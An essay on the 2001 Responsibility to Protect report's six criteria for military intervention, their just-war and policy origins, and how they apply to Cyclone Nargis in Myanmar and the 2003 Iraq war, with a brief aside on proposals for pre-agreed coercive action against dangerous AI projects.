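# The Responsibility to Protect criteria as pre-agreed thresholds for coercive action

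## Why a commission was asked to write tests for intervention

The responsibility to protect (R2P) is the principle that a state must protect its population from mass atrocities, and that other states take on that responsibility when it fails. The phrase comes from *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a twelve-member panel that the Canadian government set up. The Commission wanted governments to stop arguing about a "right to intervene" and focus on the people in danger. It also proposed six tests for deciding when states may use military force inside another state to protect its people.

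States were to accept the tests before any particular crisis arose, in the hope that governments would then argue about the facts of a case rather than the rules. At the 2005 UN World Summit, governments endorsed R2P but left out most of the tests. Some later proposals to stop dangerous AI projects also set conditions in advance for coercive action, meaning anything done to a state or other actor without its consent, from sanctions to war.

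### The Charter rules and the veto

The Commission had to work with law dating from 1945. Article 2.4 of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to attack, or threaten to attack, the "territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. Article 2.7 bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The Charter does not define that phrase, and governments disagree about what it covers, especially on human rights.

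The UN Charter allows force in two situations. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with allies, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The Council may also authorise force under Chapter VII, once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order embargoes and similar measures, or military action if it considers those inadequate. Article 2.7, which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, makes an exception for these enforcement measures.

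This scheme does not easily cover a government that kills its own people. Such a government has attacked no other state, so self-defence does not apply, and the Council can act only by finding that an internal massacre threatens international peace. During the 1990s the Council was willing to make that finding, most clearly over Somalia. By the time the Commission met, the harder problem was getting the votes in the Council to act.

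The Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, often called the permanent five. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, the drafters of the Charter gave these five a special voting power because of their key roles in founding the organisation. Any non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice an abstention counts as concurring, as the research group Security Council Report explains in *The Veto* (2015), so a permanent member must vote against a resolution to block it. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain only in decisions about peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto the use of force against itself.

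The voting record understates the veto's effect. Sponsors often don't table a draft because a permanent member has threatened to block it. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* adds that such cases are hard to document because uncirculated drafts leave no paper trail.

### Rwanda, Srebrenica and Kosovo

Three cases in five years made these rules look inadequate.

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed an estimated 800,000 Tutsi and moderate Hutu, according to UN News' *Annan calls for urgent action, even military intervention, to prevent genocide*. UN troops were in the country, and the Commission later concluded that the UN Secretariat and some permanent members of the Security Council had known that officials were planning genocide, yet the Council refused to act.

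In July 1995 Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a Bosnian enclave that the UN had declared a "safe area", and murdered more than 7,000 civilians. Peacekeepers were present, and the Commission treated this as a broken promise to people who had come to the town for protection.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, without authorisation from the UN Security Council, to end the oppression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Defenders of the campaign thought it had prevented atrocities like those in Bosnia. Critics feared the precedent it set, and some alleged that the bombing had made the killing worse.

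Rwanda and Srebrenica were failures to act, and the complaint about Kosovo was that some states had acted on their own authority. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, put both problems to the General Assembly in September 1999. He asked those who most feared force without a Council mandate whether a coalition, had one been ready to defend the Tutsi in Rwanda, should have stood aside if it did not receive prompt authorisation. He warned those who welcomed Kosovo as the start of a new era about the danger of precedents "without a clear criterion to decide who might invoke" them, and when. Two days earlier, in *Two concepts of sovereignty* (1999), he had noted that the states which intervened in Kosovo did so without even seeking the Council's authority.

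Secretary-General Annan expressly declined to propose criteria. In his Millennium Report of 2000, he asked the question again, more bluntly: if respect for sovereignty rules out humanitarian intervention, "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"? The Assembly debates that followed made little progress. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who later co-chaired the Commission, recalled them as "cantankerous exchanges" in a 2004 address also titled *The Responsibility to Protect*. By his account, supporters of intervention and defenders of sovereignty only became more entrenched.

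### How the Commission worked

Canada announced the Commission at the UN in September 2000, in reply to Annan. The model was the Brundtland Commission of the 1980s, which had joined two causes that seemed irreconcilable, economic development and environmental protection, in the idea of "sustainable development". Canada hoped to do the same for intervention and sovereignty. It shared the cost with several foundations, including Carnegie, MacArthur and Rockefeller, and the Swiss and British governments also helped.

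Evans shared the chair with Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat who had been the UN's envoy in Somalia. The other ten members included Klaus Naumann, the German general who chaired NATO's Military Committee during the Kosovo war; Vladimir Lukin, deputy speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house; Fidel Ramos, a former president of the Philippines; and Cornelio Sommaruga, a former head of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Evans considered the exercise by far the most representative yet attempted on the subject, which was not an unreasonable view, though he was its co-chair. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, however, only Russia and the United States had nationals on the commission, while China, France and Britain gave their views through consultations.

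The Commission's *Background*, an account of its own work, lists eleven roundtables and national consultations between January and July 2001, from Ottawa and Maputo to Beijing and St Petersburg. The Commission also held meetings with diplomats in New York. More than 200 people from governments, aid organisations, universities and think tanks took part. The full Commission met five times. Its members settled the text in August 2001 after spending four days going through the co-chairs' draft, then met again at the end of September to adjust it in light of the attacks on New York and Washington. In the published report, dated December 2001, they explicitly warned against using their framework for a state's response to terrorism on its own soil, which they regarded as a different problem with a clearer legal basis.

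All twelve members agreed to the final text, but the co-chairs say in the foreword that none of them got exactly what they wanted. Some would have accepted a wider range of grounds for military intervention and others a narrower one, and they also differed on how much room to leave for action without the Council's approval. They did share a view of what was "politically achievable", so the tests are a compromise that took account of what governments might accept. The members reasoned that if people with such different views could agree, states might too. But they served as individuals, and their agreement did not bind any government.

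### The six tests

The Commission remarked that there were almost as many lists of criteria in circulation as there were contributions to the debate, and thought that the differences between them were mostly differences of wording. It reduced them to six headings:

- Just cause requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing (driving a group out of an area by killing, terror, rape or expulsion), either under way or imminent.
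- Right intention requires that the main purpose of the intervention be to halt or avert human suffering, whatever other motives the intervening states may have.
- Last resort requires that states have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would not have worked.
- Proportional means limits the scale, duration and intensity of the operation to the minimum necessary for protecting the people in question.
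- Reasonable prospects requires a reasonable chance of success, with consequences that are not likely to be worse than those of doing nothing.
- Right authority makes the Security Council the proper body to approve an intervention, and requires states to ask it before they act.

The Commission called right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects the precautionary criteria. Military force must meet these four as well as the criteria of just cause and right authority. The Commission accepted a lower threshold for sanctions and criminal prosecutions.

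### Where the tests came from

Little in the list was new. Freedman (2017), in *Force and the international community*, traces the practice of setting conditions for war from the Greeks and Romans through Augustine to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. In Freedman's summary of this "just war" tradition, a war needed a lawful authority, good intent, a serious wrong to put right, a reasonable prospect of success, the exhaustion of peaceful alternatives and proportionate means. The Commission's six headings match these one for one. Evans has acknowledged that the criteria draw on this tradition. The Commission chose not to draw attention to a "Christian and Euro-Centric connection" because it wanted to articulate universal values.

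Tact was only part of the reason for that choice. Freedman observes that such rules work to the extent that everyone involved shares enough of an outlook to agree on what the rules mean and how to apply them. Medieval Christians could at least hope for that, until the Reformation divided them. A list for all UN members could not rely on a common faith, and the Commission travelled partly to find out how much agreement existed anyway. It reported finding general acceptance of some limited exceptions even in the states most opposed to infringements of sovereignty.

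The criteria also have more recent origins in defence ministries, in two lists meant to keep the United States out of wars. In October 1983 a suicide bomber killed 241 American service members in Beirut, after the United States had been drawn into Lebanon's civil war. The following year Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, published six conditions for sending troops into combat, including a vital national interest, clear objectives, public support and last resort. Colin Powell, then the country's most senior military officer, offered a similar set of questions in 1992 but warned against turning them into fixed rules, partly because he thought it better to leave an enemy unsure of American intentions.

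A British list followed in April 1999, when Tony Blair, then prime minister, gave a speech in Chicago a month into the Kosovo campaign. The published text, *The Blair Doctrine* (1999), contains five considerations: Are we sure of our case? Have we exhausted all diplomatic options? Are there military operations we can sensibly undertake? Are we prepared for the long term? Do we have national interests involved? Freedman, a scholar of war at King's College London, had drafted this passage in a few days at the request of Blair's chief of staff. Freedman called them tests in his draft, but Blair preferred the weaker word "considerations" and added that they were not absolute.

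Freedman says the worry at the time of the speech was how to control the interventionist impulse of the 1990s and answer the charge that the West was claiming an unlimited right to intervene. Many people later read the speech instead as permission to overthrow dictators.

Blair's list and the Commission's both include last resort and the chances of success, and Blair's test of being sure of one's case is at least related to just cause. This overlap doesn't establish that the Commission copied from Blair's Chicago speech, since Evans credits just war theory, and the differences matter as much as the similarities. Blair thought a national interest strengthened the case for acting, whereas the Commission merely tolerated self-interest alongside a humanitarian purpose. Blair's five considerations also include no test of legal authority. Freedman explains that Foreign Office lawyers were already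 having to be inventive about the legality of the Kosovo intervention, and that a legal test would have drawn attention to the problem. Finally, Blair's questions were for a government to ask itself, while the Commission had the much more ambitious aim of a common standard for the Security Council and all member states.

### Restraining some interventions and prompting others

The Commission intended its criteria both to restrain military intervention and to get states to act when they should. It expected the tests to "strictly limit the use of coercive military force", and denied any wish to give strong states new rationales for questionable plans. Its mandate also included moving from polemics, "and often paralysis", towards action, and Evans writes that one of the Commission's aims was a guide that could motivate governments and mobilise support when a grave case arose.

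These two jobs can conflict. Adding conditions gives reluctant governments more grounds to refuse, while relaxing them makes it easier for eager governments to intervene. Evans argued that the threshold for just cause, at least, has to be high partly so that intervention remains possible when it is most needed, because states will not respond to a call that comes too often. On that view, a strict threshold helps with both jobs. But this is a claim about how governments behave, and nobody had tested it in 2001.

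### Some terms from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at all of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, and is a rough measure of a project's size. Some people fear that a developer could build a superintelligence and lose control of it, with catastrophic results well outside the country where the work took place. They argue that if that country's government cannot or will not stop a reckless project, other states should be able to stop it before the harm occurs, because afterwards may be too late. One published draft treaty would let those states use measures up to and including military strikes.

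## Just cause: how much harm, and who establishes it

The Commission started from the rule against intervention, which it likened to the medical principle of first doing no harm. Outside force can worsen a civil war, and groups that expect foreign help have an incentive to use violence to attract it. Every exception therefore needed a justification. The Commission wanted to define the exceptions "with as much precision as possible", to give governments the best chance of agreeing when a case arose.

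### What counts and what doesn't

Large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing meets the just cause test if the harm is "serious and irreparable". Either may be "actual or apprehended". "Apprehended" means expected or feared, so the test covers deaths that have not happened yet.

"Apprehended" means expected or feared, so the test covers deaths that have not happened yet.

The loss-of-life ground covers deaths that result from deliberate state action, from a state's neglect or inability to act, or from state failure. Unlike genocide, it doesn't require proof of intent to destroy a group, and it can apply even if the killers don't work for the state and the harm stays within one country. Mass starvation or civil war after a state has collapsed can therefore qualify. So can "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes", if the state is unwilling or unable to cope or call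 for help and significant numbers of people are dying or likely to die.

The Commission also ruled out military force in response to repression that falls short of killing or ethnic cleansing, such as systematic racial discrimination or the jailing of political opponents, though such repression may justify sanctions. By that standard, apartheid as such justified sanctions but not invasion. The Commission treated a military coup against an elected government the same way, but added that the Security Council might authorise force for regional security and that the ousted government could ask for military help. It left the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad to the existing law of self-defence. A government might still have a lawful reason to use force in some of these cases, but it could not call the operation human protection.

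### "Large scale" without a number

Both grounds depend on the words "large scale", which the Commission did not try to quantify. It said that opinions might differ in some marginal cases, for instance where many small incidents build up into a large atrocity, but that most cases would not "in practice generate major disagreement".

The Commission could have given better reasons for leaving the number out. Any figure would be arbitrary, a government could try to stay just below it, and outsiders rarely have a reliable count while people are still dying. But the Commission's claim that few cases would be disputed is doubtful, and the first chapter of its own report is evidence against it. That chapter lists the questions Kosovo had raised, including whether the abuses Belgrade had committed or threatened were serious enough to warrant outside involvement. So governments had already disagreed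 about just cause in one of the cases that led to the Commission's creation.

Emma McClean, in *The Responsibility to Protect: A 'Just' Intervention?*, finds that the threshold could be criticised as indeterminate, and says the same of the version that a UN panel proposed in 2004. She suggests using the definitions of the worst crimes that already exist in international law. A crime against humanity, for example, is one of a list of acts, including murder, "committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". This definition doesn't give a number either, but there is case law on how to apply it. An international tribunal has held that the attack on the roughly 40,000 people in Srebrenica was widespread. However, states deciding whether to act would then have to argue about legal elements such as knowledge and intent, which courts normally take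 years to establish.

### Acting before the killing starts

The Commission wrote that military action can be legitimate as an anticipatory measure "in response to clear ...". Otherwise, it argued, states would be in the "morally untenable position" of having to wait for a genocide to begin before acting to stop it.

In a case like Rwanda, where UN officials and some members of the Council knew of the planning beforehand, a rule that made them wait for the first massacres would have been perverse. But the standard for acting earlier is hard to apply. The Commission asked for "clear evidence" that killing is "likely", and elsewhere for harm that is "imminently likely", but it did not say how likely or how soon. Before a massacre there are no bodies or witnesses to it, so states have to infer what a government or militia intends and is able to do, and states that distrust each other will draw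 different conclusions from the same facts. If an intervention succeeds, the killing never takes place, so there is no proof that the intervention was necessary. Despite these problems, the Commission proposed no separate procedure for anticipatory action.

### Who establishes the facts

Even with an agreed threshold, someone must establish whether a particular crisis meets it. The Commission expected rival versions of events, often produced "for the specific purpose of leading or misleading external opinion". Its ideal was a report from a universally respected and impartial body outside government on the gravity of the situation and the state's inability or unwillingness to deal with it.

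Many of the people the Commission consulted suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross as the body to establish just cause, but it was "absolutely unwilling". The Red Cross can work on all sides of conflicts because governments and armed groups believe it stays out of political decisions, and making a finding that could trigger an invasion would end that belief. The Commission thought the refusal understandable and named no other candidate. It could hardly conceive of any institution that could put just cause beyond argument in every case.

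The Commission settled for a mixture of sources. UN bodies such as the High Commissioners for Human Rights and for Refugees routinely write reports, as do aid organisations, human rights groups and journalists. If time allows, the Security Council or the Secretary-General can send a fact-finding mission. The Secretary-General can also consult well-placed witnesses and bring a threat to the Council's attention under Article 99 of the Charter, a power the Commission considered much underused.

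These suggestions are sensible, but a mission on the ground usually needs permission from the government under suspicion. This weakness matters more here than it would in most schemes, because agreeing on the criteria in advance was meant to limit later arguments to the facts. If no one can settle the facts, governments can accept the criteria and still disagree about every case.

### Cyclone Nargis

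Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 and 3 May 2008 and sent a storm surge of about twelve feet over the low-lying Irrawaddy Delta. According to the Tripartite Core Group's *Post Nargis Joint Assessment* (2008), a survey by Myanmar's government, the UN and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the official toll in late June was 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing, with about 2.4 million people severely affected. Nobody had those figures in the first two weeks, so a numerical threshold would have been of little use then. According to Ford's *Is the Failure to Respond Appropriately to a Natural Disaster a Crime against Humanity?* (2010), state television first reported about 4,000 deaths, and by 14 May the official count was 34,273, while the UN estimated that as many as 60,000 people had died.

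Myanmar's military junta was slow to let help in. It turned away American, French and British ships, left most UN relief staff waiting for visas, and at one point seized everything the World Food Programme had flown in. For three weeks it kept all foreigners out of the delta, including aid workers already in the country. It also went ahead with a constitutional referendum on 10 May, postponing the vote only in the worst-hit areas. Three weeks after the storm, aid had reached about a quarter of the victims. UN officials warned repeatedly that disease could cause a second disaster, and Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, said an epidemic could "dwarf today's crisis".

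On 7 May Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, said that France was exploring at the UN whether it could "implement the responsibility to protect" through a resolution that would authorise aid deliveries and impose them on the government. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2016) traces the argument that followed. Lloyd Axworthy, who had launched the Commission when he was Canada's foreign minister, backed Kouchner because he saw no moral difference between killing innocent people with a machete and letting them starve or die of a preventable epidemic. Ramesh Thakur, one of the twelve commissioners, pointed out that the 2001 report had listed natural catastrophes, but warned that invoking R2P over the cyclone could weaken the consensus behind it.

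Most governments replied that the 2001 list no longer mattered, because in 2005 they had endorsed R2P for genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, but not for natural disasters. Britain's UN ambassador took this position, although Britain wanted strong pressure on the junta. China maintained that a natural disaster was no business of the Security Council, and its representative compared Myanmar's handling of the cyclone with France's handling of the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people. Even Doctors Without Borders, the medical charity that Kouchner had helped to found, wrote in *Myanmar – Responsibility to Protect?* that people had raised the doctrine incorrectly. Edward Luck, Ban's adviser on R2P, told a US Senate subcommittee that the UN follows the collective decisions of its members, not "the pronouncements of independent commissions"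 (Luck 2008, *International Disaster Assistance*).

The 2005 grounds would therefore apply only if the junta's obstruction was itself a crime against humanity. In *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities*, Evans (2008) feared that stretching R2P to disasters would destroy its support in the global South, but he also thought there was "at least a prima facie case" that the generals were committing such a crime.

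Ford later examined the legal elements. The delta had no armed conflict, and so no war crime, and nothing indicated that the junta was singling out an ethnic or religious group. But crimes against humanity can consist of "other inhumane acts" as well as murder. Ford argued that knowingly denying survivors food, water, shelter and medical care could amount to such acts, and that an attack on civilians need not be violent. He considered the attack widespread because some 1.8 million people had gone without aid for three weeks, and systematic because the policy came from the top. He concluded that there was "reason to believe" the junta had committed a crime against humanity, which is well short of a verdict, and noted that nobody had settled how much proof the doctrine requires.

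Others disagreed. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2008), Alex Bellamy, of its Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, called the junta's response "deplorable" but saw no indication of crimes against humanity. In *The Responsibility to Protect and Its Application* (2008), the World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy, which supports R2P, raised the problem that intent would be difficult to show when the government was accepting some aid. The legal definitions in McClean's remedy removed the question of how many deaths are enough, but specialists were then divided over what counts as an attack.

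The Security Council did very little. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 4* (2008) judged that France's use of R2P seemed to have strengthened opposition to any Council action. France ended up asking for a briefing and a statement calling for humanitarian access, and the Council refused to issue the statement. The junta gave way in late May, first to its ASEAN neighbours and then to Ban, who flew in and obtained a promise to admit aid workers of every nationality. By mid-June, according to Luck, the international relief effort had reached an estimated 1.3 million people.

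It is unclear whether the talk of force helped. Thomas Matussek, then Germany's UN ambassador, told Junk that the French rhetoric had delayed aid by several weeks. Haacke (2009), in *Myanmar, the responsibility to protect, and the need for practical assistance*, thinks it pushed ASEAN into acting as a go-between. Both were guessing at the motives of a secretive group of generals.

Under the 2001 test, the case for just cause looks fairly strong, with a state unwilling to cope and a great many lives apparently at risk. But the storm had already killed most of its victims, so the argument for force had to rest on apprehended deaths. The evidence for those came from UN agencies, aid organisations and the press, the sources the Commission had recommended, and it turned out to be wrong. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Myanmar survivors avoid second wave of cyclone disaster* reported that summer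 that UN agencies and private relief groups agreed the feared second wave of deaths had not come. The junta's barriers to aid did not seem to have measurably increased deaths from illness or hunger. Journalists had been working mostly from Thailand, where the main story was the aid that wasn't getting in, and they and the relief agencies had underestimated how well people in the delta could look after themselves and each other.

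This doesn't clear the junta. Its own officials took part in the survey that found no deaths from lack of assistance, and the survey teams reached the delta only in June, after the restrictions had eased. Nobody knows what a longer blockade would have done. Survivors also suffered lasting harm. Human Rights Watch's *I Want to Help My Own People* (2010) found communities still short of clean water and health care two years later, and blamed continuing restrictions on relief. Still, if foreign troops had landed in mid-May, they would probably have been credited with preventing a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway.

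The Myanmar case reinforced the narrow reading of R2P. Junk searched later UN debates and found no one defending the French position. In a 2010 discussion at the UN's International Law Commission, Myanmar was described as "a model to be avoided".

The legal case for invoking R2P was stronger elsewhere in Myanmar. The World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy, which opposed invoking R2P over the cyclone, held that the junta's forced labour, forced displacement and rape of ethnic minority women fell within the four crimes. Junk puts the number displaced at about a million. These abuses had drawn much less foreign attention than the delta did, which Haacke attributes partly to the lower death toll and the lack of independent verification. They had accumulated over decades, much like the small incidents that the Commission had mentioned as a marginal case but not discussed further.

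## Right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects

States that have established just cause must still satisfy four conditions before they may use force. The Commission wanted governments to meet them "at the outset", so governments must be able to judge each condition from the plan for a war, before anyone knows how the war will go.

### Right intention

The Commission required a mainly humanitarian purpose and ruled out some aims, such as changing borders or advancing one armed group's claim to self-determination. Intervening states may have to occupy territory, but they should commit from the start to returning it or, if that proves impossible, to administering it temporarily under the UN. Overthrowing a government is not a legitimate aim "as such", although outsiders may need to disable its capacity to harm its own people.

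The distinction between disabling a government's forces and overthrowing it is hard to maintain. If the army and police are killing people on orders from the top, disabling them can amount to bringing down the government. The Commission said only that what is necessary "will vary from case to case", and governments later disagreed about this distinction in Libya.

The Commission accepted mixed motives as "a fact of life". It saw some use in self-interest, because a government that spends money and risks soldiers' lives may have to tell voters what they gain, such as fewer refugees or one less haven for terrorists. The criterion depends on which purpose comes first, but outsiders can rarely see how a cabinet ranks its reasons. The Commission therefore suggested judging intention indirectly, by checking whether several states are acting together, whether the people in danger want the intervention,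 and whether other countries in the region support it.

These checks on intention can all mislead. A coalition may share an ulterior motive, or consist of one strong state and several that owe it favours. Neighbouring governments have their own interests. Nobody can poll people hiding from a massacre, and in a civil war one group may want an intervention that another fears. The checks are still worth having because they force a government with a bad reason for war to persuade more people.

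### Last resort

States don't have to try every non-military option before using force, because there is often no time, but they must have reasonable grounds for believing that the untried ones would have failed. Where a government is fighting an insurgent minority, the Commission wanted outsiders to push first for negotiations, a ceasefire and perhaps peacekeepers. It expected the eventual settlement to give the minority some autonomy within the existing state. Outside powers could consider force only if one or both sides wrecked good-faith attempts at such a compromise and full-scale violence had begun or was in prospect.

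The last resort criterion is partly easy to check, because there will be a record of envoys, offers and sanctions, and governments can explain why they skipped other measures. But whether those measures would have worked is a judgement about something that never happened. A government that wants war will call diplomacy hopeless, and one that wants to stay out can always propose another envoy while people die.

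The Commission also wrote that force is justified only when "the responsibility to prevent has been fully discharged". Taken literally, this would deny victims protection because outsiders had failed to act earlier. The states that ignored the warnings about Rwanda, for example, could never have justifiably intervened once the killing started. The Commission can hardly have meant this, and its looser standard of reasonable grounds is the better guide.

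### Proportional means

The Commission also applied the limit on scale, duration and intensity to politics, and wanted outsiders to change the target country's political system only as far as protecting people strictly requires. It advised commanders to apply force gradually, with the aim of "protection of a population, not defeat of a state". It expected intervening forces to follow the laws of war strictly and thought there was a case for even higher standards, since these operations are narrower than all-out war.

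The text contains two standards for proportional force, the minimum that will do the job and an amount "in line with the magnitude of the original provocation". These can call for different amounts of force. A modest force might stop militias that kill enormous numbers of people with simple weapons, while a well-equipped army that kills far fewer might yield only to a long air campaign. The Commission admitted that people could argue about the practical implications in each case.

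Outsiders have less evidence for judging proportionality before an operation than during it, because governments keep war plans secret. Once it begins, they can at least count troops and see where the bombs fall. Proportional means can also conflict with reasonable prospects, since a smaller force is less likely to succeed. The two conditions are consistent in principle, because a force too small to protect anyone falls below the necessary minimum, but a government that wants a cheap war can still cite proportionality to justify sending a small force.

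### Reasonable prospects

The reasonable prospects test can rule out a rescue even where the cause is just. The Commission accepted that some people "simply cannot be rescued except at unacceptable cost", for instance if the attempt would set off a regional war between major military powers.

Applying the test means comparing forecasts of what will happen if states act and if they don't, and only one of these can be checked against what happens. Planners may be able to estimate the first weeks of fighting, but the following years are much harder to predict. The Commission did give states something concrete to ask for, a strategy for the period after an intervention, which it considered "of paramount importance". It also warned of revenge killings by people whose oppressors had just lost power. A government that can't produce such a strategy has a weak claim to reasonable prospects.

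### Paragraph 4.42 and double standards

In paragraph 4.42, the Commission acknowledged that this test would, "on purely utilitarian grounds", "be likely to preclude military action against any one ...", even if the case met all its other conditions. It found it difficult to imagine such an action succeeding or avoiding a major conflict. It said the same of other major powers without a permanent seat.

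Military action against a great power is likely to fail the reasonable prospects test because it could start a larger war. This is a forecast, and it gives nobody legal immunity. Some limited operation might pass the test, and a great power in decline could lose its protection. A small state with a powerful ally may be protected too, since attacking it could also start a larger war. The protection does not depend on the veto, because a war against one of the permanent five would be just as dangerous even if all five gave up their veto. It comes from being able to inflict great harm, so a government that fears intervention has a reason to acquire that ability.

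One objection is that the tests would permit force only against weak states. The Commission replied that being unable to mount interventions in every justified case is "no reason for them not to be mounted in any case". It added that states can still put other kinds of pressure on major powers, including sanctions, and gave Indonesia as an example. Evans says Indonesia eventually consented under pressure to an Australian-led force in East Timor.

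Kenneth Roth and Fernando Tesón took opposite sides over Iraq, but both accept that a state may rescue some victims even if others are neglected. Roth, then executive director of Human Rights Watch, wrote in *War in Iraq: Not a Humanitarian Intervention* (2004) that it would be callous to disregard the victims of one slaughter because the world was neglecting another. The United States had given Saddam Hussein's government intelligence and credits, but Roth would not deny rescue to victims of genocide because the rescuer had "dirty hands". Tesón, a law professor, argued in a debate recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005) that being permitted to rescue Joe does not oblige anyone to rescue Mary as well.

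This is a good answer to someone who opposes a particular rescue because another never took place. It is much less persuasive to a weak government deciding whether to accept the tests in advance, which wants to know why it should agree to a rule that strong states can enforce against it but nobody can enforce against them. Selectivity can also be evidence about intention, because others may reasonably doubt a state's humanitarian reasons for war if it finds them only where it has something to gain. An audience member raised this with Tesón, pointing to Iraq's oil. Tesón answered that spending resources in one country when they are needed in another is a problem of statesmanship and does not affect the justification of the war.

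### Iraq in 2003

The US-led coalition that invaded Iraq in March 2003 justified the war mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists. When no weapons turned up, defenders of the war gave more weight to Saddam's cruelty to Iraqis. Evans applied the Commission's six tests to this humanitarian argument in the International Crisis Group's *Humanity did not justify this war* (2003), and Roth assessed it against his organisation's own, very similar list. Tesón (2005) gave the fullest defence of the humanitarian case in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*.

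Roth and Evans disagreed first about just cause. Roth estimated that the Iraqi government had murdered or "disappeared" about 250,000 Iraqis in twenty-five years, including about 100,000 Kurds in 1988. By March 2003, however, the killing had declined, and he saw no evidence that mass slaughter was imminent. He thought this was enough to settle the question. Evans considered it "a close call". Cole (2004), in *Humanitarian Grounds for Iraq War?*, condemned the way the Bush administration had pursued the war but did not agree that there were no humanitarian grounds for it.

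Tesón set a lower threshold, "severe tyranny", and objected that Roth's standard rewards a dictator for finishing his massacres quickly. Roth replied that faster killing makes an intervention easier to justify while the killing continues, and that a wish to punish completed crimes does not justify a war.

**Right intention.** Roth asked his audience to imagine that, on the eve of the invasion, generals had overthrown Saddam, invited the weapons inspectors in and promised to be just as repressive. He said nobody would have invaded, which is hard to dispute. Tesón answered with John Stuart Mill's distinction between intention, which is what someone sets out to do, and motive, which is the further goal. Someone who pulls a drowning woman out of the water because she owes him $10,000 has still rescued her. Tesón argued that, likewise, the coalition intended to depose a tyrant and help Iraqis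 build a free state, whatever its leaders hoped to gain.

The distinction is useful for judging a finished act, but the Commission needed a test that works beforehand. Tesón held that the best evidence of intention is what the intervener does, including during reconstruction. He also accepted that success is part of the justification and can be established only afterwards. Governments voting on a proposed war have none of this evidence. The Commission had also refused to accept toppling the regime as an aim in itself.

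Roth cared about purpose because he thought a government whose main aim was to protect Iraqis would have made different decisions throughout the war. General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, had predicted that the operation would take several hundred thousand troops. The Pentagon's civilian leaders sent about 150,000, few of them trained in policing, and looters emptied the arms depots. Roth also blamed faith in high-tech weapons and wishful thinking, so the link to motive is plausible but unproven. Michael Ignatieff, one of the twelve commissioners, came to accept it. He had backed the war despite distrusting the administration's intentions, because he believed the results would justify the risk. A year later, in an article that Just World News quotes, he wrote, "Now I realize that intentions do shape consequences".

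The Commission's indirect checks also mostly count against the war. The force was predominantly American and British, and Roth noted that no major multilateral body had endorsed it. In the war's defense, Tesón argued that most Iraqis saw Saddam's fall as a blessing and pointed to the eight million who voted in January 2005, but that evidence, too, dates from after the invasion.

**Last resort.** Roth pointed to prosecution as an alternative to war that had not been tried against Saddam Hussein. International indictments had helped to discredit Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Charles Taylor of Liberia, but Human Rights Watch had spent years looking for a government willing to bring a genocide case against Iraq and found none. Roth admitted that he didn't know whether an indictment would have brought Saddam down. The Commission's wording allows states to skip a measure that they reasonably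 expect to fail, and Saddam's grip on Iraq gave them some reason to expect that an indictment would. But no massacre was under way, so they had time to try one. Tesón's list of principles contains no last resort condition, and his essay does not argue that the coalition met one.

**Proportional means.** Evans asked whether some 2,500 civilian and 10,000 military deaths were "an appropriate trade" for ending Saddam's capacity to persecute. Roth focused on how the coalition fought. It took great care over fixed targets, but all fifty of its strikes on Iraqi leaders missed. The air force was tracing satellite phones, which it could locate only to within about 100 metres. In a city, that area contains many buildings, so a precise strike on one of them could still miss the leader. Roth estimated that the army's cluster munitions had killed about 1,000 people.

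Tesón objected that this confuses the justice of a war with the conduct of its soldiers, and that the Allies' war against Hitler would fail the same standard. He was right that individual violations do not make a war unjust. But the size and aims of an operation are part of the decision to go to war, and they pose a more serious problem for the humanitarian argument. The Commission measured proportion against the force needed to protect people from slaughter. Since no slaughter was in progress or in preparation, that standard gave very little justification for an invasion, least of all one that replaced the whole political system.

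**Reasonable prospects.** Roth thought this was the one condition the war had probably met, judging by what people knew in March 2003. In May 2003 Evans said that nobody could yet tell whether it had been met. By October 2005 Roth had become more doubtful. He estimated that an average of about 10,000 people a year had died under Saddam and, using figures from the monitoring group Iraq Body Count, that the war was killing people at about the same rate. If anything, this comparison is too favourable to the war, because Saddam's average includes the massacres of 1988 and 1991, which were long over. In spring 2005 Tesón had seen signs that the insurgency might be winding down, although he warned against enthusiasm. In the debate that autumn he said of the aftermath that "we snatched defeat from the jaws of victory", but he still defended the decision to invade.

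The humanitarian case for the war fails the Commission's criteria, most clearly right intention. Evans was more cautious, calling it "a very large call" to say that the war had satisfied all the criteria apart from Security Council approval. Tesón could accept many of these failures and still support the war, because he treats the tests as principles that "incline our judgment" rather than as necessary conditions. In his view, ending a terrible tyranny can outweigh a missing ally or a deceived public. Many people reason about ethics this way, but the approach has a weakness as a rule for governments to agree on in advance, because each government would decide for itself how much a failed test matters.

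### Georgia in 2008

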